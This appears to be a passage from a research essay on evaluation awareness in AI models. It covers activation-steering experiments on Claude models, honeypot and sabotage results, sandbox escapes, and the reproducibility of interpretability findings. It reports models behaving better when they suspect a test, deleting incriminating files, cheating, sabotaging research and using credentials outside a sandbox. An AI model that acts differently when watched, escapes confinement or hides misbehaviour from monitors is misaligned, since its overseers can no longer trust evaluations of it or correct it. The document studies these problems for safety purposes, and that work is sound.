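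Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to 8–9%, while most of the others left it at zero or raised it to 1–5%. As a control, the team suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen features. Mentions of tests fell less, and the model took no harmful actions, so not every strong disturbance makes this model misbehave. The control is a looser match for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the team set their strength separately.

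The effect was smaller on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Account favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% | Recognition, in part |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most | Mostly dispositions |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Dispositions, weakly |

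For research sabotage, "a few percent" means one or a few responses out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from none. The better evidence for dispositions is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of these scenarios without any steering. The evidence from financial crimes is weak because the model rarely mentioned a test even without steering, so steering may have had little to suppress.

The team also steered a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved earlier in training. Under the same steering, the snapshot misbehaved more than the final model, and in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests it could not have distinguished from real use.

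Steering can change behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant, so Anthropic looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted harmful actions better than chance, but only weakly. The features probably influence the model's normal behaviour but explain little of its variation.

Two less interesting explanations remain possible. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual even for a misbehaving model. Or the directions may mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

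Even if recognising a test does improve the model's behaviour, the model need not be deceiving anyone. Anthropic points out that thinking about a test might remind it of its principles. A model that needs this reminder and a deceptive model would both behave worse in real use, so researchers can make a claim about how often the model misbehaves without knowing which kind it is. They do need to know before claiming that monitors would catch the misbehaviour, because a deceptive model might also try to hide it.

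Researchers can check the steering method on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua reports that he and his colleagues trained several models to act differently in tests than in deployment. They then used steering to make the models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would otherwise have triggered the test behaviour, and vice versa.

A second check tests whether the direction can separate prompts in a dataset unlike the one that supplied it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores each prompt by projecting every token's activations onto the direction and averaging the results, then measures how well the scores separate the prompts. Good separation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

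### Later models

According to Hua, steering Claude Opus 4.5 again made it mention tests less often but hardly changed how often it misbehaved. This favours the dispositions account if steering stopped the model from recognising tests, and not just from mentioning them. Hua would be more confident that it did if the mentions had stopped completely, and notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer. A commenter objected that even if they had stopped, steering might only have made the model less willing to say controversial things, while it still recognised tests and acted accordingly. Anthropic partly addressed this by also steering in tests that the model had not remarked on.

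In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as finding that the February 2026 model of that name showed modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

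These readings make different predictions for the conditions that matter, and thezvi remarks that testing them shouldn't be so difficult. One could collect real misuse attempts from usage logs and match each with an invented request for the same thing. If the model is cautious only because invented requests look like tests, it should refuse the real ones less often, and steering should barely change that rate. If suspicion is how it recognises misuse, it should refuse both equally often, and steering should lower both rates.

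The question has become more pressing with newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine a model). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same model with stricter safeguards) also more often suspected that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

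In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small independent experiment that added one line to a honeypot prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.2 result favours the recognition explanation. The Fable 5.1 result is ambiguous, because the line would add no information if the model already assumed it was in a test. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it does the converse of steering by adding a belief instead of removing one.

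Anthropic measures how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. Investigators use interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that suspicion shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that these scores don't show whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

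Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave better in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being in a test far more often there than in the logs.

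The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text. Neither the dispositions account nor the simple recognition account predicts this pattern. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

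### Would another analyst reach the same conclusion?

The 14 directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had effects ranging from none to 8–9%, so an analyst who tried only one could have reached either conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity*, by Ajay Pravin Mahale, measured this kind of dependence on the analyst's choices for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of the system's general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

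He preregistered a grid of analysis choices, all taken from published software: how to search for the circuit, how to ablate, where to get replacement activations, how to measure success, how strict a threshold to use, how to word the prompts and which prompts to sample. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each of these circuits into a statement such as "early layers, distributed over many components".

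If n(c) combinations give statement c and N combinations give any statement, the share of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n(c)[n(c) − 1] / N(N − 1)

F was 73.2%. The two most common statements contradict each other. The first (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, and the second (28.5%) to late layers and few components.

Under Mahale's criterion, evidence is fit to file only if the most common statement makes up at least 1 − α of all the statements, where α is the disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. Even with a generous α of 20%, the statement would need 80%, about twice what it got. The analyst must also list the choices a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that writes the statements. A regulator can apply the rule without deciding which analysis is right.

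Standardising the analysis helped less than one might expect:

| Held the same in both analyses | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

Circuit size matters most, but it results from analysts' other choices. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the analysts' circuits carry some information about the model.

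Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can carry out one computation, so the statements might describe a single mechanism in different words. Mahale checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected from their overall accuracy if their successes were unrelated. That is evidence against a single mechanism, but his pool also contains circuits that few researchers would defend. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. At the other extreme, circuits with at least 5,000 connections supplied 87% of the instances of the most common statement. Random circuits of those sizes also all yield a single statement, so the agreement among these large circuits is weak evidence about GPT-2.

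The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when he published. His criterion also measures only agreement between analyses, so a false statement could pass if every analysis supported it, and a vague statement passes more easily than a precise one. The criterion therefore complements an adversarial test, which can show that a widely accepted statement is false.

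### Auditing after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuing process instead of a single threshold. It begins with the dispute over permutation networks, in which the first two papers were both peer-reviewed but each only partly right. Someone relying on either one could not have known this until the third paper appeared.

They want researchers to post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial results on a shared platform, where others can comment on them and revise them at any time. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines for auditors, much as biologists agreed on what a report of a gene-activity experiment must contain. The platform would also record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If someone showed that the "fake or suspicious content" feature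 also responds to something unrelated to tests, researchers could use this record to find every safety claim that relies on that feature.

Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, because a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong. They also advise against trusting an auditing system before people have tried it out. The proposal depends on volunteers, who can't repeat the steering experiments on closed models such as Claude without the developer's help.

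### Requirements for a settlement

The evidence on test recognition suggests that a safety claim can rest on a settled dispute only if researchers ran the decisive experiment on the deployed model, with the instructions, tools and safeguards it will have in use. The two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted differently to the same steering, so a result for one would have been misleading about the other. External evaluators can also end up testing a different version from the one deployed. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

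The inputs must include the situations the safety claim covers, especially those where the explanations predict different behaviour. For test recognition, that means real tasks or very good imitations. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even simulations based on real conversations can fail if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, because the model may detect this.

Another team should repeat the experiment with its own code and grading method before a safety claim rests on the result. Anthropic's researchers chose their steering strength by trial and error, looking for visible effects without garbled text, and another team might have settled on a different strength. On grading, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the use of evaluators that mostly came from the same family of models as the model under test, because their agreement may reflect shared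 assumptions.

The conclusion must also hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. For steering, the rival camps could list the directions, layers, strengths, scenarios and graders that a competent researcher might choose. They should make this list when they register their predictions. They could then report what share of the combinations supports the conclusion, and Mahale's criterion would apply directly.

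A settlement also needs an error rate. If a model takes no harmful actions in 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be up to 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure. These figures assume that the scenarios are independent, which is often false. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic says that one set of tests consisted of many variants of three stories. The model recognised all three as tests, and Anthropic did not report the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

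Finally, the result can't be relied on once the model changes. Steering had a clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hardly any on Opus 4.5, and Hua suspects that a change in training was responsible, since Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resemble honeypots. New evidence can also be a reason to reassess a claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". A safety case could state in advance which kinds of retraining and which incidents would require a new test.

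### Are useful predictions enough?

One can object that this asks too much. Safety work needs correct predictions, and Méloux and colleagues noted that these may not require a unique explanation. Engineers might reasonably prefer a crude rule that has worked a hundred times to an elegant but untested mechanistic explanation.

The honeypot results partly support this view. Anthropic did not know how recognition influences the model's behaviour, but steering still warned the company that a perfect score was too good to be true. Some safety claims also hold on both accounts. As quoted by Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took fewer harmful actions in the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 whether one uses the unsteered 0% or the steered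 8–9%. (The comparison is not quite fair, because the 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from the unsteered model, which may have recognised some tests too.)

The objection is weaker for claims about real use. The rule of thumb that models behave better when they suspect a test would have predicted the wrong direction for OpenAI's six models. Hsu and Arnesen found this by comparing tests with real use, without looking inside the models, so good records of real use can sometimes replace an explanation. Such records don't help before a model's release, or with harms so rare and serious that nobody can wait for examples.

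No one has shown that the steered rate of 8–9% predicts how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real situations like the honeypots. The rate predicts this only if steering removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested and leaves everything else intact, which would be false if one of the rival explanations of the result were correct. Ruling out those rivals would make the rate usable, even if several detailed accounts of the mechanism remained possible.

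A developer who can't rule out the more pessimistic explanation can assume its prediction is correct and ask whether the risk is acceptable. It might be for a chatbot that only drafts letters. But an agent that deletes evidence in 8% of such situations should not have access to a company's files, so a developer who wants to give it that access has to find out which explanation is right.
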